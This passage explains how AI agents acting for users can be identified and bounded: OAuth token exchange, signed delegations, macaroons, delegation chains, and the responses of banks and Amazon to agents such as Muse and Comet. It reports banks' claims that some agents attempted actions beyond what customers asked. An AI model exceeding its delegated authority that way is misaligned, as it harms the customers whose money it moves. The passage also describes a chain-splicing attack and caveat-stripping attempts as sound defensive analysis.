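OAuth has an equivalent for software. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, describes how a program can swap the tokens it holds for a new one that names both the user and the program acting for her. The swap takes place at an authorisation server, the server that issues tokens. If the airline runs its own, Maria's booking could go as follows:

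1. Maria logs in on the airline's own page and approves Northbridge's agent. The server gives Northbridge a token that represents Maria. In the exchange, this is the subject token.
2. Northbridge obtains a second token that identifies its agent, the actor token. The airline's server may have issued it when Northbridge registered, or it may come from another issuer that the airline accepts.
3. Northbridge sends both tokens to the server and asks for a new one to use at the booking system.
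4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and decides whether this actor may act for this subject.
5. If so, it issues the new token, which the agent attaches to its booking request.

Apart from its expiry date and signature, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "login.airline.example",
  "aud": "bookings.airline.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "northbridge-agent" }
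}
```

| Field | What the airline's booking system learns | Whose word it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| "iss" (issuer) | Which server made the token | The server's, confirmed by its signature |
| "aud" (audience) | The server made the token for this booking system | The server's |
| "sub" (subject) | The request concerns Maria's account | The server's, which in turn relies on Maria's login |
| "act" (actor) | Northbridge's agent is acting for her | The server's, which in turn relies on whoever issued the actor token |

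The two names together do not prove that Maria agreed to anything. RFC 8693 leaves the decision in step 4 to the server's policy. A well-configured server looks up Maria's approval or checks the subject token for an optional field, "may_act", that names who may act for her. One that does neither might let any registered travel firm act for any customer whose token it holds, and the resulting token would look the same. The airline knows the policy if it runs the server, but if another company does, the airline has to trust that company's claim that it asked Maria.

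Using OAuth does not guarantee delegation either. The actor token is optional, and if Northbridge sends only the subject token, the server may return a token with Maria in the "sub" field and no "act" field. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation too. It is safer than sharing a password, because the token can expire within minutes and cover only bookings, but the booking system still can't tell from the token that an agent is involved.

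A token that names both the agent and the party it acts for shows only whom the server issued it for. If a thief copies a bearer token and sends it, the "act" field will still name Northbridge's agent. To guard against this, the airline can require proof of possession, or a Web Bot Auth signature from an address that belongs to the agent named in the token.

Maria benefits too, because if she changes her mind about Northbridge, the airline can stop issuing tokens to Northbridge's agent without affecting her password or her other apps.

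### A delegation that Maria signs

In the exchange above, it is the server that signs the statement that the agent acts for Maria. South and colleagues propose that she sign it herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that lets people log in to one service with an account at another. The company that handles the login is the OpenID provider. Maria logs in to her provider, registers the agent there, and issues a delegation token. Northbridge's agent would then give the airline:

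- **A user identity token**, which the OpenID provider signs and which describes Maria. It is the same token that an everyday login produces.
- **An agent identity token**, which contains an identifier for the agent and possibly a description of its abilities and limits. The agent's owner controls the keys behind it.
- **A delegation token**, which Maria signs. It sets out what the agent may do and until when, and can say where to check whether she has cancelled it. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a digest of each.

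The airline can use the digests to check that the items in the set belong together. If Northbridge attached Maria's delegation to a different agent, the airline would compute the digest of that agent's identity token and find that it didn't match the digest Maria had signed.

The tokens correspond to the facts that South and colleagues want a third party to be able to verify. The agent identity token supports the claim that the caller is an AI agent. The user identity token and the delegation token together support the claim that it acts for a specific person, and the limits in the delegation token show what she has permitted. (How the provider knows that she is Maria is a separate matter.)

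These claims are not equally well supported. The second claim has stronger support than it would in a token exchange, because neither the OpenID provider nor a poorly run authorisation server can create a delegation without Maria's key. But few people keep their own signing key. South and colleagues suggest that a vendor could register the agent automatically in the background when the user creates it. If the vendor also generated and stored Maria's key in the background, her signature would show only that Northbridge had used the key, and the airline would again have to trust Northbridge.

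As with Web Bot Auth, a caller makes the first claim only if it chooses to. An agent that logs in with Maria's password, for example, presents no agent identity token.

South and colleagues also consider replacing the OpenID tokens with verifiable credentials. Because the agent can present these directly and reveal only the details a recipient needs, no central provider has to see every service that Maria's agent visits. But developers would have to rebuild features such as revocation and audience checks, for which OpenID Connect already has well-tested software. They expect a mixture of the two to be the most practical. They also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that a service can refuse if the assistant tries to complete a personal form with something from Maria's office documents.

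### Where current standards stop

In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation altogether. Agents would use "on-behalf-of" flows, in which they prove what the user has delegated to them and remain identifiable as separate from the user. A service would then have to authenticate both the software and the user, and record that the user meant to delegate.

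According to the white paper, existing OAuth standards do this well when one organisation manages the user's account, the agent and the tools, for example when an employee's agent uses the company's internal tools. Maria's booking involves Northbridge, the airline and perhaps an OpenID provider, and nobody administers all three. Existing standards may be inadequate in such cases, according to the white paper.

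South also describes agents that don't fit a token with one user and one actor. Five colleagues with different permissions might share an agent in a chat channel, which no popular protocol supports. An agent may also switch between acting on its own behalf and acting for a user. Northbridge's agent might check fares overnight for Northbridge's own records and then book a seat for Maria, and it should have access to her account only for the booking. An agent that operates a website through a browser, as Muse does, can bypass tokens entirely because it clicks buttons meant for people.

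In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project on how existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, could be used to identify agents and record who delegated authority to them. NIST invited comments until 2 April. The paper is the first stage of such a project and sets no requirements for banks or airlines.

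### The banks' response

Muse launched in September 2026, and within weeks large financial firms had to say publicly how they treat agents that log in as customers. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". A spokeswoman said outside companies may not collect customers' passwords and use them to enter accounts, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Three days later, Citigroup said the same of AI agents on its own platforms, and Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week his firm blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money. Gulf News reports that Morgan Stanley has also started blocking outside agents.

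JPMorgan and Citi still let customers share information such as balances through open-banking services, which connect banks to other companies' apps. An agent can read a balance this way but can't pay a bill.

Wells Fargo changed its contract instead of imposing a general block on AI tools. From 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests that come through a third-party AI tool as the customer's own, according to *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The bank also reserves the right to block particular tools.

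JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents and also has a similar clause, which predates the October headlines. Its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, said the bank would rely on an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally" and had no obligation to investigate the agent's authority. The customer is responsible even if the agent misinterprets or exceeds her instructions. According to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, a newer version prohibits outside tools from using customers' logins and took effect on 27 October, but the National Law Review gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

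If a customer gives her password to an AI tool and the password later leaks to somebody else, Citi's new terms let the bank treat what that person does as authorised by the customer, according to More. Bank of America tells customers not to share their passwords with AI tools and warns that they are responsible for the consequences if they do.

A bank may both refuse agents and declare in its contract that their acts count as the customer's, because it can only block the agents it recognises. The password check doesn't distinguish an agent from its owner, so the bank must rely on other signs, such as unusual browser behaviour, and will miss some agents. The contract makes the customer responsible for the agents the bank misses. If an agent presented a credential that named it, the bank could refuse the agent, or limit it to payments under €50, without guessing.

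### Security or competition

Dimon says the block is for safety, and there are risks even if no agent is malicious. A company that stores thousands of customers' banking passwords is an attractive target for thieves. An agent that has misread an instruction can move as much money as the customer could. Gulf News, summarising reports by Reuters and Axios, writes that banks have seen agents attempt actions that seemed to go beyond what customers had asked for.

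So far, though, there is little evidence of harm. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money because of this activity, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents in its systems. Schwab has blocked few attempts for a firm of its size. A bank need not wait for losses before closing a route it considers unsafe, but these reports don't show how often harm has occurred.

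Banks also stand to lose money. The National Law Review cites a warning by Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, that agents could automatically move savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. Banks fund their lending with these cheap deposits, and one estimate put the potential cost to them at $47 billion a year. Bank shares came under pressure in September when Muse topped the app download charts, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). JPMorgan has begun piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' money to where it earns more. It had earlier clashed with data-sharing firms when it moved to charge them for access to customer data.

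Both explanations predict what the banks have done so far, because forbidding agents to move money prevents theft and also keeps deposits in place. A bank's response to an agent that identified itself, carried a delegation from the customer and accepted a low spending limit would help distinguish them. Most of the security objections to shared passwords would not apply to such an agent, so a bank that refused it while offering its own agent for the same task would appear to be protecting its deposits. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has given no date for letting them act in accounts. Schwab is developing connections that let agents see information without moving money.

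On the night of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant with a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, that the agent does not identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' passwords. These are reasonable objections to impersonation. Meta is developing a protocol named Poppy to signal to companies that a personal agent is acting for a customer.

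But a name would not have been enough to get Muse in. Two days later, Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's robots.txt file disallows 99 named bots from the whole site. They include GoogleAgent-Shopping, which, unlike Muse, has a name that a site can list there. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* notes that Amazon also develops its own agents. Amazon's security complaints may all be justified, but its policy goes beyond them.

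### Whether a password makes the agent Maria's representative

The banks' clauses settle by contract when an agent's acts bind the person it claims to represent, which the common law would otherwise have to decide. The simplest case is actual authority. If Maria told the agent to buy the ticket, the purchase binds her, whatever the airline knew at the time. But the airline didn't hear what she told the agent, so it may have to rely on apparent authority, which can bind Maria even if she never gave the agent permission.

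Section 2.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the US common law on agents, sets two conditions for apparent authority. The third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority to act for the principal, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal has conveyed, in words or by conduct. An agent can't create apparent authority by announcing it. If the airline believes "I act for Maria" only because the message contains those words, its belief is traceable to Northbridge, not to Maria. The belief would be traceable to Maria if she had added Northbridge to her account on the airline's website, or had let it book three earlier trips for her and paid for them all without objection.

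A shared password is a harder case. One reason to treat it as a sign of authority is that Maria chose to hand it over, knowing that the airline treats anyone who enters it as entitled to use her account. A principal can convey authority by entrusting someone with an object that outsiders recognise as a mark of it, such as a signed letter, and a password might be the digital equivalent.

This argument has two problems. First, someone who presents a letter of authority shows that he is a representative, so the reader can form a belief about his authority. When an agent logs in as Maria, the airline believes it is dealing with Maria and has no belief about any agent's authority. Second, the airline sees the same login when a thief uses her password, even though Maria has then conveyed nothing to anyone, so it can't tell from the login whether its belief is traceable to her. An airline whose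 own terms forbade sharing passwords would also have to explain why it was reasonable to read a login as permission for somebody else.

There may be no representative here. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On that view, an agent that Maria runs on her own laptop is a tool, and its booking is hers. Northbridge, however, is a company that runs the software for her, so it could itself be her representative.

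The bank agreements avoid these difficulties. A customer who accepts JPMorgan's terms tells the bank directly, before any agent appears, that it may treat the agent's instructions as her own. The bank can then base its belief that the agent acts for her on a document she accepted, and doesn't need to infer this from the use of her password. The legal reach of such clauses is less certain. Citi's clause is subject to applicable law, and according to The National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law on customer authorisation and liability may need clarifying where software carries out the transaction.

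A delegation token could do the same job more precisely. It is a statement from Maria, in a form the airline can check, that this agent may do specific things for her until a set date. If the agent bought a ticket outside those limits, the airline could hardly claim that her statement had led it to believe she had authorised the purchase.

### Maria's permission and the airline's

Even a perfect delegation from Maria shows only that she wants the agent to use her account, not that the airline has to accept the agent. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over a similar question since November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders, and Perplexity argued that such software inherits the permissions of the user it acts for.

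In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, barred Perplexity's Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the company.

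The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which required it to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorisation. The court concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed them at all. As Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains, Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user was the one accessing the site. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

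The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents may access online platforms for their users. The ruling is provisional because the judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claim, and the lawsuit remained open in San Francisco. Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

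The customer's permission and the company's permission remain separate after the ruling. The ruling makes it harder to accuse an agent's maker of hacking when a customer has sent the agent, but it does not oblige a company to serve that agent. Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks after losing the appeal, relying on its contract with the shopper. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use*, which concern the bank's own permission, treat AI agents designed to get around a restriction as unauthorised entry to its systems. A banking source quoted by Gulf News, speaking of the customer's permission, said that nobody can automatically call an agent's activity unauthorised when the account holder shared her login voluntarily.

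The credentials differ in which of these permissions they carry. When the airline's own server issues a token naming Maria and Northbridge's agent, the token records the airline's decision to admit the agent, along with Maria's approval if the server asked for it. A delegation token that Maria signs through an outside provider records only her approval, so the airline can verify every signature on it and still refuse the agent.

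## What the agent is permitted to do

A delegation that names Maria and Northbridge's agent doesn't specify how much the agent may do for her. The sentence "I may spend up to €400 on a flight to Lisbon" combines an action, a destination and a spending limit, and the airline needs all three to come from someone entitled to set them. The usual format for permissions in a token can express only the action.

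### From one-word permissions to amounts

OAuth expresses permissions as scopes, short strings that each stand for a set of actions. A token lists its scopes separated by spaces, as in the example "email profile phone address" from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693). Each service decides what its own strings mean. If the airline defines a scope called "payments", its booking system can check only whether the token contains that word, so a €385 fare to Lisbon and a €3,850 fare to Sydney both pass. The airline could define a scope called "lisbon-flight-max-400", but it would then need another string for every destination and amount, and its software would still treat "max-150" and "max-400" as unrelated strings, not as a lower and a higher limit.

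Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), discuss a similar case, a transfer of €45 to one particular merchant. Their standard lets a service define its own types of permission, with named fields. For Maria's flight, Northbridge might request this:

```
{
  "type": "https://airline.example/flight-purchase",
  "locations": ["https://bookings.airline.example"],
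  "actions": ["purchase"],
  "destination": "LIS",
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00" }
}
```

The standard defines a few general fields, such as "actions" and "locations" (the systems where the permission applies), and the airline has added the last two. The authorisation server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field, or that lacks a required one. If the server ignored unknown fields and Northbridge misspelled "maximumAmount", Maria could authorise a flight at any price. If the request is valid, the server shows Maria the details and, if she agrees, issues a token linked to them. The booking system can then compare the destination and the €385 fare with what the token allows.

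An object that lists several values in several fields grants every combination of them, which can include combinations its writer did not intend. Suppose Maria wants a flight to Lisbon and a hotel in Porto. If Northbridge puts "flight" and "hotel" in one field and "Lisbon" and "Porto" in another, it has also asked for a flight to Porto and a hotel in Lisbon. Northbridge needs two separate objects to request only what she wants.

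The airline knows about the €400 limit only from the server that asked Maria, and has to trust that server. The type's definition determines what the limit covers, such as whether a checked bag counts towards it. RFC 9396 provides no standard way to publish such definitions. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, notes that clients therefore rely on agreements made outside the protocol, and proposes a format for definitions that they could look up automatically.

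Agent permissions are mostly not yet this detailed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, reports that A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to outside tools, standardise only coarse scopes. A precise limit also doesn't help if it is the wrong limit. The survey describes one design that selects an agent's scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. If the selection is too broad, the token gives the agent a permission that Maria never meant to give.

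### Narrowing a permission without asking the issuer

Suppose Maria also wants a hotel in Lisbon, and her bank gives Northbridge's agent a token for travel payments of up to €400 each. The agent delegates the hotel booking to a sub-agent run by another firm, Lodgewell, which should pay no more than €150. Northbridge could relay all of Lodgewell's payment requests itself, or ask the bank for a second token with a lower limit. Both require an extra party to be available at the right moment. It would be simpler if Northbridge could make the lower-limit token itself.

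Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token, called a macaroon, that any holder can attenuate without contacting the issuer. Each restriction in a macaroon is called a caveat. Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short digest. Without the key, nobody can compute the right digest for a new message or recover the key from a digest.

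The bank picks a secret root key K for token number 7319. The chain then runs as follows:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7319")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount ≤ €400")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount ≤ €150")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "payee = Hotel Miramar")
```

Each digest is the key for the next line. The bank computes the first two lines and gives Northbridge the token number, the €400 caveat and s1, but neither K nor s0. Northbridge computes the other two lines and gives Lodgewell the token number, all three caveats and s3. A macaroon contains only the last digest in its chain, so Lodgewell never sees s1 or s2.

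When Lodgewell's agent asks the bank to pay the hotel, it sends the macaroon with the request. The bank looks up K, recomputes the chain from the caveats it received, and compares the result with s3. If they match, the bank checks the payment against every caveat. A payment of €140 to Hotel Miramar satisfies all three. A payment of €200 satisfies the €400 caveat but not the €150 one, so the bank refuses it.

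Lodgewell's agent might try to get round the lower limit in several ways:

- It deletes the €150 caveat. The bank now computes a different chain, in which the digest for the payee depends directly on s1. The agent would need s1 to produce a matching digest, and it can't recover s1 from s3.
- It changes €150 to €400. It would again need s1 to compute the new second digest.
- It adds "amount ≤ €1,000". This is allowed, and the digest will match, but the €150 caveat is still there and the bank requires every caveat to hold.

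A macaroon permits only the requests that satisfy all of its caveats, so adding a caveat can shrink the set of permitted requests but never enlarge it. The bank doesn't need to work out whether €150 is narrower than €400, or know who added which caveat.

The protection fails if Lodgewell obtains s1, for example because Northbridge forwards its own macaroon by mistake. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief who copies Lodgewell's can use it within the same limits. Birgisson and colleagues suggest adding caveats that restrict the token to one internet address, make it expire after a few seconds, or require the sender to prove it holds a particular private key. Since the bank checks each payment separately, two payments of €140 would both pass unless the bank also keeps a running total.

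Birgisson and colleagues regard their main innovation as a caveat that a third party has to satisfy. Northbridge could use one to require fresh confirmation from Maria's login provider that she is still logged in. The caveat contains a new key, encrypted once for the provider and once so that the bank can recover it. The provider checks the condition and uses the key to make a second macaroon, perhaps valid for one minute, which Lodgewell's agent sends with the first. Before sending them, the agent's software binds the two together so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the confirmation elsewhere. The bank doesn't need to deal with the provider, because Northbridge chose it. If Northbridge chose badly, the extra condition gives no protection, but the €400 limit still holds.

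#### Who can verify the token

Checking a macaroon requires the shared key K, and anyone with K can also make macaroons, so the bank can't give K to Hotel Miramar. If Lodgewell's agent shows the hotel its macaroon, the hotel can read "amount ≤ €150" but has to ask the bank to find out whether the bank or Northbridge had anything to do with it.

Public-key signatures remove this restriction. In a pattern that Birgisson and colleagues also describe, the bank signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may pay up to €400, and Northbridge has the matching private key. Northbridge generates a second key pair, signs a statement that the holder of the second key may pay Hotel Miramar up to €150, and gives the second private key to Lodgewell. The hotel can check both signatures if it has the bank's public key. Lodgewell can't discard the narrower statement, because it would then have to prove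 that it holds Northbridge's private key.

This was slow at the time. On their test server, generating a key pair with RSA, then the usual method, took 54,000 microseconds, while computing a keyed hash took 2.8. Newer signature methods generate keys far faster, and Biscuit, a later token format, uses chained public-key signatures of this kind. With these signatures, the hotel can verify the limits itself, but it still has to ask the bank whether the token has been cancelled.

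Macaroons have no formal standard. Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them, and adds that the library most people treat as the standard is "quirky, not widely liked". His slides also show that macaroons can work inside OAuth, with fields such as the scope, audience and expiry date as caveats. If several caveats give different expiry dates, the earliest applies.

### Three agents in a row

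Lodgewell doesn't deal with small hotels directly, so it passes the booking to an agent run by a third firm, Roomdesk. Hotel Miramar, now the recipient, gets a request from Roomdesk's agent on behalf of a guest who has probably never heard of Roomdesk.

If the agents use OAuth token exchange at every step, the authorisation server can record the path by nesting one "act" field inside another:

```
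{
  "iss": "login.travel.example",
  "aud": "hotel-miramar.example",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "roomdesk-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "lodgewell-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "northbridge-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" names the current actor, Roomdesk's agent, and the innermost names the earliest. Jones and colleagues allow the hotel to base its decision on the current actor and the top-level fields, but not on the earlier actors, which are listed only for information. If the hotel has had trouble with Lodgewell, it can see that Lodgewell was involved but may not refuse the booking for that reason. The inner fields show that Lodgewell's agent came before Roomdesk's, but they don't include any limits, such as the €150.

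South warned in the OpenID Foundation's white paper that agents which create sub-agents produce complicated chains of permission, without clear mechanisms for narrowing those permissions as agents pass them on. Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2026 propose such mechanisms.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It gives each job an identifier at the start that stays the same through every exchange. An agent joins the recorded chain only when it acts towards the next system, not when it receives a token. In the "declared" version, the recipient trusts the authorisation server's claim that the chain is continuous. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running digest that commits to the proofs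 so far. An auditor can inspect the proofs themselves later only if somebody has kept them.

Either version can show the hotel the whole chain, part of it, or only the current actor. Northbridge may have commercial reasons not to tell every hotel which suppliers it uses. But a hotel that wants to base its decision on who was involved needs a version that discloses them.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other weakness, that "act" captures only the identity of each actor. It proposes that every step preserve what the user originally authorised and limit what the next agent may do. Another proposal at the IETF adds a signed receipt for each step that records which server added each agent to the chain. This is useful when the agents use different authorisation servers, because the hotel would otherwise have to rely entirely on the last server.

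AIP, CAPMAS and VERA are research designs that address the same problem. Zhou and Zhang report that AIP uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific actions, and that CAPMAS combines macaroons with software that selects scopes by meaning. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIP uses Biscuit for its restrictions and writes them in Datalog, a logic language. VERA, which deals with cancellation, treats delegations as lines in a graph and lets an administrator cut one line while an agent keeps any access it has through another.

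The hotel can check different things depending on which of these approaches the agents use. The middle column below applies if they use the verified version with the whole chain disclosed, and the last column applies if they use a chain of public-key tokens that starts at Maria's bank.

| Link | Nested "act" fields alone | Signed proofs of each step | Chained public-key token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to Northbridge | The server reports that Northbridge's agent came first | Northbridge's agent signed for its step; the server vouches for Maria's consent | The bank signed the €400 limit; the bank vouches for Maria's consent |
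| Northbridge to Lodgewell | The server reports Lodgewell's name | Lodgewell's agent signed for its step | The holder of the first key signed the €150 limit |
| Lodgewell to Roomdesk | The server names Roomdesk's agent as the current actor | Roomdesk's agent signed for its step | The holder of the second key signed any further limit, and the sender holds the third key |

The hotel can learn who took part from the signed steps, and what each participant allowed the next one to do from the public-key token. It needs both because the token may not show that the first key belongs to Northbridge, and the signed steps don't show that the limit was €150. This is presumably why designs such as AIP combine identity with attenuation.

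Little of this is in use. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. The drafts by Prasad and Liu expire in December 2026 unless renewed. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposed a consistent way of using "act" across token types, but that version expired on 1 November. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

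The IETF draft *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* is more modest and has got furthest. It covers agents and recipients that use different authorisation servers. Northbridge's server would issue a signed grant, which the agent would exchange at the hotel's server for a token that the hotel accepts. Agents repeat this procedure at each boundary between organisations. The IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, asked for final comments by 11 May. The procedure carries identity and permissions across a boundary, but the hotel's server still has to interpret permissions issued elsewhere.

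### Does a valid chain carry Maria's authority?

With the right tokens, the hotel might reason that every link is valid and no wider than the one before, so Maria authorised the last step. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Maria gave Northbridge's agent a permission and let it pass part of that permission on.
2. Each later agent received its permission from the agent before it, as part of this job.
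3. No agent's permission is wider than the previous agent's.
4. All the permissions are still in force.
5. The booking falls within the last permission.

If all five premises are true, the booking is within what Maria allowed. If the hotel understands the token's terms, it can test the last premise by comparing the booking with the token, but the other four are harder to test.

#### Comparing two permissions

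Suppose that Lodgewell's permission says "travel, up to €150" and Roomdesk's says "accommodation with breakfast, up to $160". To decide whether the second is narrower, a server needs an exchange rate and a rule for whether "travel" includes breakfast. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is no standard mechanism for comparing two arbitrary sets of authorisation details, because each service defines its own fields. For example, permission to write includes permission to read on one service but may not on another. They advise servers against simply comparing the two sets field by field in most cases.

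The draft by Prasad and colleagues doesn't solve this, because business authorisation policy is outside its scope. Signed proofs can show that Roomdesk came after Lodgewell in the chain even if a server had mistakenly given Roomdesk a wider permission.

Macaroons and similar tokens avoid the comparison because the verifier tests the request against every caveat. But the verifier must then be able to interpret all the caveats, including those that a distant firm added in its own vocabulary. If it skips the ones it doesn't recognise, it removes restrictions that the sub-agent was unable to remove, so it has to refuse the request. A secure chain can therefore still fail at the hotel if Lodgewell and the hotel use different terms for the same thing, such as breakfast.

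A caveat also restricts only what it mentions. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service that lets users read files and later adds a command to delete them. Old macaroons that never restricted the type of command would now permit deletion, even though nobody changed them. The service can prevent this by refusing the new command for all old macaroons, or by including its version number in each macaroon as a caveat.

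#### A permission cancelled midway

Maria approves the trip at 10.00. At 10.05 Lodgewell's agent gets a token by exchange, and at 10.10 Roomdesk's agent gets one that is valid for an hour. At 10.15 Maria cancels Northbridge's permission. At 10.20 Roomdesk's agent books the room.

The hotel finds a valid signature, a current expiry date and an unbroken chain. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging a token does not tightly link the old token to the new one. When a token is cancelled, a server may also cancel the tokens that came from it, but the standard doesn't require this. Signed proofs of each step don't help, because Lodgewell's agent really did take its step at 10.05. Zhou and Zhang describe the same difficulty in agents' work more generally, where a sub-agent may carry on after the agent above it has changed the plan.

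Shorter lifetimes limit the damage. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the new token is valid for only one minute. In Maria's case, such a token would have expired before she cancelled. Roomdesk's agent would have had to ask for another, and the server could have refused if it checked whether her approval still stood. For a macaroon, Northbridge can add a caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a service that tracks cancellations. If the bank keeps root keys in a database, it can also delete K, which immediately stops every macaroon in the chain from working, including those it doesn't know exist.

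Deleting K also cancels permissions that Maria wanted to keep. She may have fallen out with Lodgewell but still want Northbridge to buy her flight. VERA's approach of cutting one line in the graph is more selective, but it can leave an agent with another valid path to her. Suppose Roomdesk's agent also works for Maria through her employer's travel office. If she cuts the line between Northbridge and Lodgewell, the agent rightly keeps its access through the travel office. But the booking it is about to make came through Lodgewell. To refuse that booking, the hotel must know which path it came by, not just that the agent has some valid path to Maria.

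#### A link from another chain

A delegation chain can be false even when every link in it is genuine. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that nested "act" entries are plain data, with no signature on the individual steps. The server's signature covers the finished token, so an attacker can't edit the names in it, but he may be able to get the server to sign a false combination.

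Suppose Lodgewell holds two tokens from unrelated jobs. One represents Maria and is for her trip. The other identifies Roomdesk's agent, and Roomdesk sent it as part of a job for a customer named Omar. An intruder in Lodgewell's systems submits Maria's token as the subject token and Roomdesk's as the actor token. A server that checks only that both tokens are genuine will issue a token in which Roomdesk's agent acts for Maria, although Roomdesk had no part in her trip.

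The weakness came up on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026, where Ayesha, a participant, asked about the existing "may_act" and audience checks. Both are worth using, but neither ties a token to a particular job. If Maria's token names Roomdesk's agent as a permitted actor because of an earlier trip, the "may_act" check passes. The audience check passes too if both tokens are meant for this authorisation server.

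The signed steps of Prasad and colleagues address the problem more directly. Roomdesk's agent would have to sign a proof of its step in Maria's job, and the intruder has only a token from Omar's job. Proof of possession would also stop the intruder from using the false token, but not from obtaining it.

#### Permission to delegate further

Even an intact chain, with narrower permissions at every step, doesn't show that Maria wanted Northbridge to delegate to others. She chose Northbridge, perhaps because she had read its privacy policy, and two firms she didn't choose now know where she will be sleeping. Attenuation limits what they can do with her money, but it doesn't establish that Northbridge was entitled to involve them. Zou and colleagues list unlimited chain length among the weaknesses of current systems.

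Maria's bank could tie the token to Northbridge's private key, so that no other firm can use it directly, or the token could state how many times a holder may pass it on. Neither measure stops Northbridge's agent from accepting instructions from Lodgewell's agent and sending them on under its own name, with its own key and within its own €400 limit. The hotel would then see a single link from Maria to Northbridge, and every check on it would succeed.

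## Whether the principal approved this action

Maria may have let Northbridge's agent spend up to €400 on a flight to Lisbon without ever seeing the fare it chose. "Maria approved this €385 fare" therefore claims more than the sentence about the limit. A standing permission covers every purchase within its terms, including flights that the airline hasn't yet put on sale. An approval covers one purchase, with a particular seller, date and price. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the difference as a formula, in which a user U delegates a capability κ to an agent A:

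Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

The crossed arrow means that the delegation does not imply authorisation for a specific request q.

Maria can approve a purchase by reviewing and confirming the finished booking, or she can sign conditions in advance and let the agent buy whatever meets them. The agent's claim that she approved the purchase is strictly true only if she saw the booking. If she signed conditions, the accurate claim would be "Maria approved limits, and this fare is within them".

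### The mandates in AP2

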